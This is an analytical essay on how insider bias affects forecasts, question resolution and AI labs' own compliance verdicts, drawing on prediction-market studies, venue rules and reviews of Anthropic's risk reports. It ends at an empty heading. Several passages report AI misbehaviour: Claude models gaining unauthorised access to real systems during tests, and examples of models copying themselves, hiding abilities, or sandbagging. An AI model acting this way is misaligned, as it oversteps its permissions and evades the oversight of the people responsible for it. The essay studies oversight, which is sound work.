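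An earlier draft by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) describes who traded. Any Google employee could bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. Prizes were small, about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. People working on the project being bet on, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet optimistically. New employees were also optimistic. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money.

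The new employees may have been optimistic because they applied to a company they already believed in. But most of them had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suspect that they hadn't yet learned to treat deadlines as goals rather than predictions. That explanation fits their trades, since they were most optimistic when trading on deadlines and on demand for Google's products.

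Across the market as a whole, the bias was concentrated in questions about whether projects would finish on schedule, which employees could influence. Markets on product quality and demand showed no significant optimism. Staff may have been trying to impress their managers, who could see the prices on the company's intranet. But mood probably accounts for some of the bias, because it also followed the share price. On days when Google's shares rose by 2%, the market price of good outcomes was 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, and the effect soon vanished. An attempt to impress managers would have no obvious reason to rise and fall with the stock. If lab employees are similar, they might assign a lower probability to a breach after a good week for the company's valuation, for no reason connected with safety.

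Evidence from the other two firms is harder to use. The 2013 draft reported almost no bias at the third firm, which it identifies as Koch Industries. But Koch's markets were about outside events such as commodity prices and elections, so its staff weren't judging their own work. The draft also reported optimism at Ford about which new car features would appeal to focus groups. Those markets ran for only about two weeks in the form studied, and the published paper's abstract mentions optimism only at Google.

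The optimism in Google's markets, present in 2005, had essentially disappeared by the end of the data in 2007. Within any one market, though, it tended to grow as trading went on. Experienced traders profited by betting against the bias, and unsuccessful traders tended to drop out. This is encouraging, but these traders got clear results every quarter on dozens of goals. Someone forecasting breaches at Lab X would mostly see questions resolve to No, and might never learn whether the lab had kept its promises or had failed to disclose a breach.

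Employees can be blunt about their employer. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire an executive for a new project, and its staff kept betting that it would fail again. A senior manager drew laughter at a company meeting by saying he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and then changed the hiring plan. However, joking about a broken safety promise is riskier for employees than joking about a missed hire.

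Employees also get much of their information from the same few people. An earlier paper on the same markets, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* by Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), found strong correlations between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of each other. Such correlations need not mean that anyone is biased, since neighbours may be sharing good information. But they do make a group of insiders less reliable than its size suggests. If the errors of n forecasters all correlate with each other by an amount r, averaging them removes only as much error as averaging this many independent forecasters would:

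> n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters (10 / 5.5). If ten engineers from one team all forecast 10%, their combined forecast may be little more informative than one engineer's.

### Analysts whose bank sold the shares

Studies with small prizes and fictional companies can't show what people do when their careers depend on a favourable opinion. Stock analysts in the early 1990s are a closer comparison. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank, the underwriter, organises the sale, and analysts at the same bank then advise investors on whether to buy. The analysts' pay depended partly on their reputation for accuracy and partly on how much underwriting business they helped to win.

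Underwriters investigate a company before selling its shares, so their analysts should know more about it than others do. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested whether that advantage outweighed their conflict of interest. They collected 214 "buy" recommendations on companies that had gone public in 1990 and 1991, and compared each share's return with the returns of companies of similar size.

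| Average return relative to similar-sized companies | Recommended by the underwriter's analyst | Recommended by another bank's analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year, the underwriters' picks were 18 percentage points behind. They also rose less around the announcement, which suggests that investors discounted the underwriters' advice a little, but not nearly enough. The underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had just been falling, when their clients most needed help.

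Michaely and Womack tested whether underwriters simply employed worse analysts by comparing 14 banks' advice on their own clients with their advice on other banks' clients. Twelve of the 14 gave better advice on the companies they had not underwritten, where they had no relationship to protect, even though they presumably knew less about those companies.

The study is less clear about why. Some analysts may have deliberately overstated their opinion of the shares. Others may have become attached to companies they had helped to sell. It is also possible that companies tended to hire whichever bank thought most highly of them, and that the bank's analyst then recommended the shares in good faith. Michaely and Womack favoured the first explanation, and 23 of the 26 finance professionals they surveyed chose it over the last. A survey of opinions can't settle the question, but there was also documentary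 evidence. In 1992 the Wall Street Journal quoted an internal Morgan Stanley memo that described a policy under which "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

An engineer at Lab X who forecasts its safety in their spare time is under less pressure than these analysts, whose bonuses depended on the clients they were judging. A lab's head of policy or communications is much closer to the analysts' position.

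### When a biased insider is still worth hearing

Insiders may still forecast better than outsiders, because their information can improve their forecasts more than their bias worsens them. The Brier score lets us compare the two effects directly. Suppose Lab X has a 40% chance of reporting a breach in half of all quarters and a 20% chance in the other half, and only insiders can tell which kind of quarter it is.

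| Forecaster | Forecast in a bad quarter | Forecast in a good quarter | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest outsider | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Honest insider | 40% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Insider who is ten points too low | 30% | 10% | 0.21 |

The biased insider's forecasts are as accurate as the honest outsider's, and they would be more accurate if the insider had a smaller bias or better information. The insider's forecasts still rise when trouble is more likely, so a reader who knew they were ten points too low could add the ten points back and match the honest insider's accuracy. In practice, though, nobody knows how many points to add.

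The analysts' bias evidently outweighed whatever extra information they had. At Google, people on a project and their friends made no systematic profit from betting on it, while experienced engineers with less reason to be biased did well. By analogy, the most useful forecaster of Lab X's breach report may be an employee who understands the safety work but isn't responsible for it. That employee would still have a conflict of interest from holding shares in the lab.

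Insiders can also be more worried than the public. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. That November, anonymous colleagues at two labs told Axios they had similar fears. These cases show that not everyone at a lab is complacent, but they don't show that insiders worry more than outsiders on average, since contented employees rarely make news. People who choose to work on AI safety may also have been unusually worried to begin with, so selection can make part of a lab's staff too pessimistic.

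Critics also have conflicts of interest. A watchdog group attracts attention and donations when it finds a violation, and someone who quit a well-paid job at a lab has a reason to believe that leaving was right. Critics' and employees' biases may partly cancel if a forecast combines the judgments of many kinds of people, but there is no reason to expect the two groups to be equally large or equally biased.

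### One former employee's account

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), in late November 2026. The letter describes several of these routes to bias. In Zarkesh's account, staff who believe that Anthropic is likelier than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. People whose identity rests on altruism find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. These biases are hard to recognise when colleagues are intelligent, well-meaning and share them. Zarkesh had doubts while at the company but did not "fully appreciate the extent" of this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

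That last point fits the experiments, in which people knew they were biased but underestimated how much. Zarkesh also calls the company's founding premise sincere and gives the company "a great deal of credit" for recent sacrifices, including letting in outside evaluators and delaying its next large training run, so the letter doesn't read like an attack.

Zarkesh's letter is evidence that a capable, well-placed insider came to see their own judgement as skewed. It doesn't show how many colleagues are in the same position. It also doesn't show whether any of them would misjudge the chance of a reported breach, because it is about whether Anthropic is good for the world. Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic, and those who leave and write about it are not a typical sample. Zarkesh had also spent the three months in hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety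 and journalists. Those people share assumptions too, so some of the change in Zarkesh's view may have come from adopting theirs.

Unlike the laboratory studies, the letter suggests that insiders may judge competitors too harshly. Zarkesh came to distrust a low opinion of competitors, especially OpenAI, more than any other belief, because Anthropic's case for racing ahead depended on it. An insider with that bias might forecast their own lab's breaches quite accurately but overestimate other labs' breaches.

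### The missing comparison

No public dataset appears to compare lab employees' forecasts about their own employer's safety with outsiders' forecasts on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, surveys panels of experts about AI, and such panels would be a good place to collect this data. General questions about AI risk wouldn't be enough, because if lab staff are less worried than academics about AI as a whole, that might reflect better information, a different temperament or a bias in either group.

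A better test would borrow Michaely and Womack's comparison by asking employees of several labs to forecast the same kind of breach at every lab, including their own. Suppose staff at Lab X say 10% for Lab X and 25% for Lab Y, while staff at Lab Y say the reverse. Both groups are equally optimistic about the industry, but each favours its own employer by 15 points. Inside information could still explain part of that gap, so the researchers would have to wait and compare the forecasts with what happened. They would also have to keep the answers confidential, because employees might otherwise give tactful forecasts instead of sincere ones.

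## What goes wrong when an insider writes or resolves the question?

A biased forecast from an engineer at Lab X is one of many, and more accurate forecasters can outscore the engineer. But if the engineer writes or resolves the question, they influence the answer used to score everyone, and much of that influence comes before anyone makes a forecast.

### Setting the question

An insider can make a lab look good just by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose Lab X's framework contains 20 promises and the lab has secretly broken four. Someone who wrote questions about five promises picked at random would catch one broken promise on average. An insider who knows which four to avoid can write five questions that the lab is sure to pass. Every question would resolve correctly, and the lab would appear to have a perfect record. Outsiders can post their own markets, as the AI researcher Samuel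 Albanie has urged, but they have to guess which promises to ask about.

The author can also influence the answer through the question's wording. "A breach" could mean any missed requirement, or only a failure of the safeguards on a dangerous model. An insider who knows that the lab will soon admit to filing some paperwork late knows that the question would resolve Yes under the first definition and No under the second. Metaculus recommends checking whether a clairvoyant could tell you if the criteria were met, a test devised by Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. If the lab's framework is vague, even a clairvoyant who saw everything that happened at Lab X might not know whether the framework covered a particular failure.

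The question's author also decides whose evidence counts. *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic…* is about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It accepts confirmation from five labs or from outside bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, so a lab can't prevent a Yes by keeping quiet. But it also accepts "credible private confirmation", which other forecasters might never see. A Yes on those grounds would reveal that a confidential finding existed. A companion question about detecting deceptive models counts only publications by the labs' own researchers.

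Question writers have a practical reason to rely on the lab's own statements. Metaculus rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the work. Anyone can check in 15 minutes whether a lab has published a statement, but comparing a long incident report with a safety framework takes longer.

An insider who writes the question can also choose a deadline that favors one answer. If Lab X plans to publish its report on 3 July, an insider who knows the schedule can set the deadline at 30 June, which won't look suspicious because it is the end of a quarter. On Manifold, the creator can also extend the closing date later. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question has opened.

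Strict criteria leave the resolver less to decide, but they make the question writer's choices matter more. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on resolving forecasts, finds the same trade-off in accounting. Because companies put pressure on their accountants, the profession limits individual judgement and relies on the people who write the standards. The essay points out that those people have conflicts of interest too, and that their failures affect everyone who uses the standard.

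### What the price measures

Suppose there is a 5% chance that Lab X reports a clear breach by 30 June, and a 20% chance that it reports something unclear, such as a failure that its framework may or may not have covered. The resolver rules Yes on every clear case and on some fraction y of the unclear ones. The fair price of a Yes share is then

> 0.05 + 0.20 × y

| How the resolver treats unclear cases | Fair price of Yes |
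|---|---|
| Rules Yes on all of them | 25 cents |
| Rules Yes on half | 15 cents |
| Rules Yes on a tenth | 7 cents |
| Rules Yes on none | 5 cents |
| Annuls the question and refunds everyone | 6.25 cents |

The lab behaves identically in every row. Traders who know the resolver will take that person's habits into account, so the price reflects the resolver as well as the lab. If traders discover halfway through that the resolver works at Lab X, the price of Yes might fall from 15 cents to 7, and a journalist could easily report the drop as good news about safety.

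Readers can't tell from the price how much of it reflects the chance of a clear breach and how much reflects the way the resolver is expected to rule on unclear cases. If there is a 20% chance of an unclear case, a price of 15 cents is consistent with a 5% chance of a clear breach and a resolver who rules Yes on half of the unclear cases. It is also consistent with a 13% chance of a clear breach and a resolver who rules Yes on only a tenth of them.

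The resolver's intentions are also valuable inside information. If traders expect unclear cases to split evenly between Yes and No, a No share costs 85 cents and a Yes share costs 15. But the No share is worth 95 cents if the resolver plans to rule No on every unclear case, and the Yes share is worth 25 if the resolver plans to rule Yes on all of them. Either way, the resolver can expect to make 10 cents a share without knowing anything about the lab.

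A resolver who also forecasts can improve their track record in the same way. If they enter 5% and rule No on every unclear case, they can expect a Brier score of 0.0475. An outsider who enters 15%, expecting unclear cases to split evenly between Yes and No, can expect 0.0575. The insider looks like the better judge of Lab X because they decided what counted as a breach.

Insiders can favor their lab in ambiguous cases without acting in bad faith. Auditors in an experiment, who were also judging ambiguous cases, approved more of a company's accounts when they imagined that it had hired them, even though they had no money at stake.

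Annulling a question can also favour one side, even though it looks neutral. Suppose a resolver has paid $850 for 1,000 No shares, and a fair judge would rule Yes on an unclear case. Ruling Yes costs the resolver $850, while annulling returns it. If the resolver annuls only the cases they would otherwise lose, they can never lose money on an unclear case.

Traders can also exploit refunds. A commenter on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* describes a bettor who notices an ambiguity, keeps quiet and bets on whichever side pays more. If the creator rules against them, they demand a refund. An employee who knew Lab X's framework well would be good at spotting such ambiguities. Manifold now lets only moderators and staff cancel a market, although creators can resolve one to a percentage if they think the truth lies between Yes and No.

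Under its January 2025 rulebook, Kalshi may pay each side the last traded price if it can't determine the outcome, so a Yes share last sold at 10 cents pays 10 cents. This reduces the resolver's discretion but gives anyone with a large holding a reason to manipulate the price just before trading stops. If Kalshi considers the last price unfair, a committee can set a different payout.

### Two markets about AI safety

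Unclear cases are common in real questions about labs. CoinRithm's *Will Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind voluntarily act in accordance with Trump's executive…* (2026) lists a Manifold market on whether the three labs would follow Executive Order 14409 throughout 2026. In June the market stood at 59%, with eight forecasters. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the…* describes what is apparently the same order, which asks companies to share new models with the US government for up to 30 days before wider release.

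A lab that gave the government a single day would arguably satisfy "up to 30 days". The sharing provisions are also voluntary, and most of the big developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the…*. The resolver therefore has to decide what counts as complying with a request, and whether a lab that carries on as before has complied. They may also have to decide how to resolve the question if two labs cooperate fully and the third skips a minor model.

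An employee who handles government relations at one of these labs could answer some of this much better than an outsider, since what the lab shared and when might never become public. Manifold's rules would let such an employee create and resolve the market. This isn't evidence that one did, and the question would be ambiguous no matter who created it.

One remedy is to have an outsider decide. The creator of Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* did this with a prediction for 2025 that Rob Toews had made in Forbes. The creator promised to follow Toews's verdict in his later review, even if they disagreed, and felt free to bet because they had no power over the result.

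This kept the decision from someone who might bet on the question, but it left Toews judging his own prediction. He had a reason to conclude that he had been right, and wide discretion over what counted as an "incident". His examples included a model trying to copy itself to another server, or hiding its abilities during a test. One commenter suggested that a Tesla driving itself into a truck might count, in which case the first incident had already happened.

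The market has traded at 48%. One trader wrote that they would gladly bet it down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and the resolution didn't rely on Toews's own assessment, because they had found many of his earlier rulings questionable. If the price was near 48% when they wrote, this trader attributed more than half of it to the judge and the loose definition. This is one person's opinion, but it describes the same effect as the Lab X calculation.

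An outside resolver also needs to understand the subject. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or even as a "restaurant", and the dispute went to an arbiter. Most sensible people could arbitrate that bet, but deciding whether a lab's safeguards met its own standard takes specialised knowledge, and many people with that knowledge work at a lab or used to.

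### Changing the rule or the event

Lab X can avoid breaching its framework by changing it first. If a safety test is running late, managers could delete the requirement the day before they release the model, and the missing test would not count as a breach. Labs may have good reasons to revise their frameworks, and some revisions are large. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

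An author could prevent this by tying the question to a named version of the framework, but labs revise their frameworks so often that a six-month question could easily outlast that version. A lab is unlikely to report failures against a document it no longer uses, so after a rewrite, a question that needs the lab's confirmation would almost never resolve to Yes. An improvement could also count as a breach of the old text, for example if the lab replaced a weak test with a better one.

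It would be better to add a second question, asking whether a particular requirement will still appear word for word in the framework on 30 June. Anyone can check that without expert judgement, although harmless rewording would count as a change. If the breach question stood at 5% and the chance of the requirement disappearing at 30%, readers would learn that the lab was more likely to change the requirement than to admit breaching it.

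A lab might also withdraw its framework. Metaculus might then annul the question, and the lab could avoid being judged on whether it kept its promises. Question writers can prevent this by stating in advance how the question resolves if the framework is withdrawn.

Some insiders can change the event itself. The officer who approves Lab X's breach report could move publication from 28 June to 2 July. If that officer held 10,000 No shares, they would pay $10,000 instead of nothing, and the delay would look like ordinary editing. An employee who held Yes shares could insert a sentence into a long report, admitting that the lab had filed some required paperwork late, and that could be enough for the question to resolve Yes.

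Causing a serious safety failure to win a bet would be far more dangerous, but also much harder to hide, and small markets offer little reward for it. Metaculus still asks question writers to avoid questions that would encourage illegal or harmful interference if the stakes were high enough. It makes exceptions for questions of wide public interest, and a question about a lab's safety would probably need one.

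To address this risk, Kalshi bans trading by people who can influence an outcome, "no matter the scale" of the influence. Kalshi's *Stopping insider trading* describes an online video that seemed to show a candidate for governor of California betting on his own race. Kalshi banned him for five years and imposed a tenfold financial penalty. It has also announced employment checks and a review of each contract's risks, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Adds Employment Checks, New Safeguards To Fight Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The review covers whether a market depends on corporate information and whether a small group could know the outcome early, both of which are true of the Lab X question.

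US regulators might not allow the contract. The CFTC, which oversees these exchanges, has proposed a rule for deciding whether contracts involving unlawful activity are against the public interest (*Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026). One factor is the threat to market integrity. California law now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a contract on a breach might fall under this rule, depending on its wording.

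A trading ban wouldn't help if Lab X delayed its report for reasons unrelated to the market, such as a product launch. People who had correctly predicted the report would still lose. The question writer can fix much of this problem by adding a grace period: the question would resolve to Yes if the failure happened by 30 June and the lab reported it by 31 December. Moving the report by four days would then usually not change the result, but everyone might have to wait another six months for their scores.

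### How the venues handle disputes

The four main venues differ in how much they let a resolver with a stake in the outcome decide.

| Venue | Who rules on an unclear case | How traders can object | Limits on resolvers who bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | The market's creator | Report the ruling to moderators | Creators may bet, but moderators can act if they profit from an unclear ruling |
| Metaculus | Administrators, or a Resolution Council named in the criteria | Ask administrators to re-resolve | Employees can't enter competitions |
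| Polymarket | Whoever proposes an outcome, then UMA token-holders after two challenges | Post a bond, typically $750 | None in its published resolution rules |
| Kalshi | Its markets team, or a three-member committee | Ask Kalshi to review, but the committee's payout decisions are final | Committee members can't vote where they have an interest |

Manifold gives an insider the most freedom. Under its guidance, moderators should correct a ruling that everyone agrees is wrong, but leave one that can be defended, "even if poorly". A creator who profits greatly from an unclear ruling gets the benefit of the doubt and a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. An employee of Lab X could therefore settle one unclear case in their own favour and probably keep the winnings.

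Grugett defends this system by arguing that people opt in, and can stop betting in someone's markets if they dislike how that person resolves them. This protects traders best when the creator posts many markets and wants to keep them betting. It protects them less against an insider who posts a single question about their own lab, and it doesn't protect a journalist who quotes the market price without having bet.

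Manifold has a better rule for a similar problem. If only the creator or their friends can know the answer, as with "Will I eat pizza tonight?", the market normally doesn't count towards the site's leagues. According to Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, it can still count if the creator doesn't trade, gives friends no advantage and says at the start what concrete evidence they will provide. Those conditions would suit a lab employee too.

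On Polymarket, a lab employee could propose an outcome, challenge someone else's, argue in the public debate and vote with UMA tokens, all without giving their name. Polymarket can also add context to a market's rules after trading has begun, as long as it keeps the question's fundamental intent. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA*, written by users, calls these clarifications Polymarket's main way of shaping outcomes, because UMA voters usually treat them as authoritative.

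The voters also often treated a market's price as a sign of how it should resolve, according to Polymarket Guide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy*. This is circular, because a trader with enough money can push the price up and so help bring about the verdict they bet on. After several disputed rulings, Polymarket had begun to distance itself from UMA by August 2025, though it still uses UMA votes as a last resort.

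Metaculus' competition rules exclude employees of Metaculus and its partners, including sponsors, as well as those employees' immediate families and households. If Lab X sponsored a tournament on AI safety, its engineers couldn't compete, but Metaculus staff would still have to resolve questions about the company paying for the tournament.

Panels such as Metaculus' Resolution Councils and Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee can reduce one member's influence, but how much depends on the voting rule. Suppose two outsiders would each rule Yes on half of the unclear cases and an insider on a tenth, all deciding independently. If a majority decides, the panel rules Yes on 30% of unclear cases and the fair price is 11 cents, halfway between the 7 cents if the insider decided alone and the 15 cents if an outsider did. If a Yes has to be unanimous, the fair price is only 5.5 cents, because any member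 can block a Yes and the insider votes No on 90% of unclear cases. The other members might also defer to the person who knows the lab best, which would bring a majority verdict closer to the insider's view.

Kalshi requires at least two of its committee's three members to be "public directors", who are meant to be independent of the exchange. Anyone with an interest in a matter must disclose it and stay out of the decision. But if the contract names Lab X's own reports as its source, even a completely independent committee has to rely on the lab's account of what happened.

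Banning resolvers from betting is easy to explain, and fairly easy to enforce if the site's operators know who its users are. But in tiny markets, like the one with eight forecasters, a ban would exclude the creator, who may be one of the best-informed traders. It also would not remove larger interests, such as an employee's shares in the lab.

A rule that also covered shares and salaries would stop lab employees from resolving questions about their own employer. Outside resolvers could recover some of the lost expertise by inviting an employee to give signed written evidence without a vote. They would still lack any facts the employee was not free to disclose, and those may matter most in a dispute about an unclear breach.

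## How reliable are labs' own verdicts on their compliance?

Even if lab employees were barred from resolving forecasting questions about their employer, they would still judge its compliance. Before Lab X releases a model, someone at the company has to decide whether the model has reached a dangerous capability and whether its safeguards satisfy the lab's safety framework. If they decide that the lab complied, it has no breach to report, and any question that depends on the lab reporting a breach resolves to No.

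A lab's verdict on its own compliance determines what it may sell. If staff wrongly judge a model dangerous, the lab immediately loses money through delays and extra safeguards, whereas it may lose nothing for months if they wrongly judge it safe, and other people may suffer most of the harm.

### Who decides

In the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic reached a verdict in four steps:

1. Staff check whether a new model is notably more capable than earlier ones. The usual trigger is a fourfold gain in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods, or six months of further tuning.
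2. If it is, they test the model for dangerous capabilities, including versions without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.
3. If they cannot show that the model is far enough below a threshold, they treat it as having crossed it.
4. They send a written report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, for approval. High-risk cases also go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

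Anthropic has since rewritten much of the framework and now gives its verdicts in periodic Risk Reports. The Trust can request an outside review of these reports but had not done so for the August 2026 one, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critique of it by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also starts with automated tests, which experts can follow up with a closer study. A staff Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, a model that reaches an "alert threshold" in testing needs a response plan. Then, before general release, an internal council must accept a safety case, which is a structured argument that the lab has reduced the risk enough.

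All these people are insiders, except the outside directors and trustees. Outside experts advise the labs but do not make the decisions. This is self-review, in which an organisation checks work it is responsible for.

Even an outsider with full access would struggle to tell when a lab's verdict is wrong. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that labs do not usually make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, so two honest experts can interpret the same test results differently.

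### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The fullest public account of the survey is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and surrounding software. The most reassuring answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

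Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic then messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants "believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

That was not quite right, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a significant problem in its original review and wrote a second version on the understanding that Anthropic would correct the wording.

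The answer options are a bigger problem. If all 16 respondents had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous verdict, although few people would call a 40% chance of replacing junior researchers within three months low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting respondents enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have biased the answers. Its first line described it as one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in ASL-4", a level at which Anthropic's framework required stronger safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these issues minor, but both push towards the answer that would spare Anthropic extra work.

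METR worried that staff might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up messages, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. But even without pressure, a lab can distort the result by following up only with staff who gave one of the two answers. Suppose a lab surveys 100 staff, and 30 believe that a model meets the threshold while 70 believe it does not. A fifth of each group misread the question and give the wrong answer, so the lab counts 38 Yes answers, 14 of them mistaken. If it then questions only those 38 people, the 14 correct themselves and the count falls to 24. The lab never questions the six who believe the model meets the threshold but answered No by mistake, so the final count is six too low.

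A sample of 16 is also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had immediately answered No, up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Staff may also misjudge how AI affects their work. METR doubts that people give calibrated answers on this, partly because of its own experiments. In one from 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In a survey like this one, that error would make employees overrate a model, which would work against the lab's interest.

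METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a key field of research. If it had only had the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer from weak evidence. The flaws in the survey's design mostly favoured the company, as they would if the process were biased. But Anthropic itself disclosed the five dissenting answers in the document it published with the model, and it gave METR the full list of questions. Careless survey design would explain the result about as well as bias would.

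By August, the same judgement had become harder to make. According to Mowshowitz, an unreleased Anthropic model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

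A forecasting question on whether Anthropic's models were dangerous could fairly resolve No while one on whether they had crossed the threshold resolved Yes. Outsiders would find it hard to check either answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw extensive internal data this time, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

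### Same rating, different reasons

Anthropic's August report also covered misalignment, which roughly means an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend and would object to. The Next Web reported that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as carrying out a harmful plan without revealing it in their written reasoning. Others are that the known forms of misalignment do little harm, that testing would probably have revealed severe misalignment across many situations, and that safeguards would probably stop most of what remains. According to Mowshowitz, these claims together implied that the risk was very low, but Anthropic settled on "low" to allow for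 its own uncertainty.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and thought its report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

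The reasons matter because they give different predictions about the next model. Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

> risk = probability of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards miss

Suppose Lab X and an outside reviewer both rate a model's risk at 0.1, on a scale where 100 is a certain catastrophe. When a more capable model arrives, they disagree sharply:

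| | Probability of misalignment | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab X, current model | 2% | 50 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Reviewer, current model | 20% | 1 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Lab X, next model | 2% | 50 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Reviewer, next model | 20% | 50 | 50% | 5 |

The lab expects good training and safeguards to keep the next model about as safe as the current one, but the reviewer thinks the current model is safe because it is weak, and that the risk will rise fiftyfold. A headline saying the reviewer "agreed with the lab" would hide this disagreement.

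METR could not check everything behind the rating. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, without the wider access METR had for its November assessment, and called their review relatively lightweight. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

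Reviewers who see only what the lab has written cannot detect bias in what it chose to write about. If Anthropic had included only flattering evidence, even impartial reviewers might have agreed with it. The internal version evidently contained some unflattering examples, which counts against selective evidence as the reason reviewers agreed. But it also means that outsiders read a more reassuring document than METR did.

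### What a lab finds when it checks itself

A lab can honestly report no breach because it has not looked for one. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Mowshowitz notes that nobody at Anthropic noticed this until events at OpenAI prompted the review.

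The first search also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases as serious as those four.

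Anthropic disclosed all of this itself, which a lab more concerned with its reputation might not have done. But it was slow to find the incidents, and it found the last one only because outsiders were going to look at the files. In a letter to the US Congress, it also played the incidents down as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a description it later retreated from. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the letter better.

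The errors in the survey summary, the first count of incidents and the letter all made Anthropic look better. If each error had been equally likely to make Anthropic look better or worse, all three would have made it look better one time in eight. That is weak evidence of bias, and it is weaker still because critics look hardest for errors that make a lab look good, and few people would have had a reason to correct Anthropic if it had exaggerated a failure.

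### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

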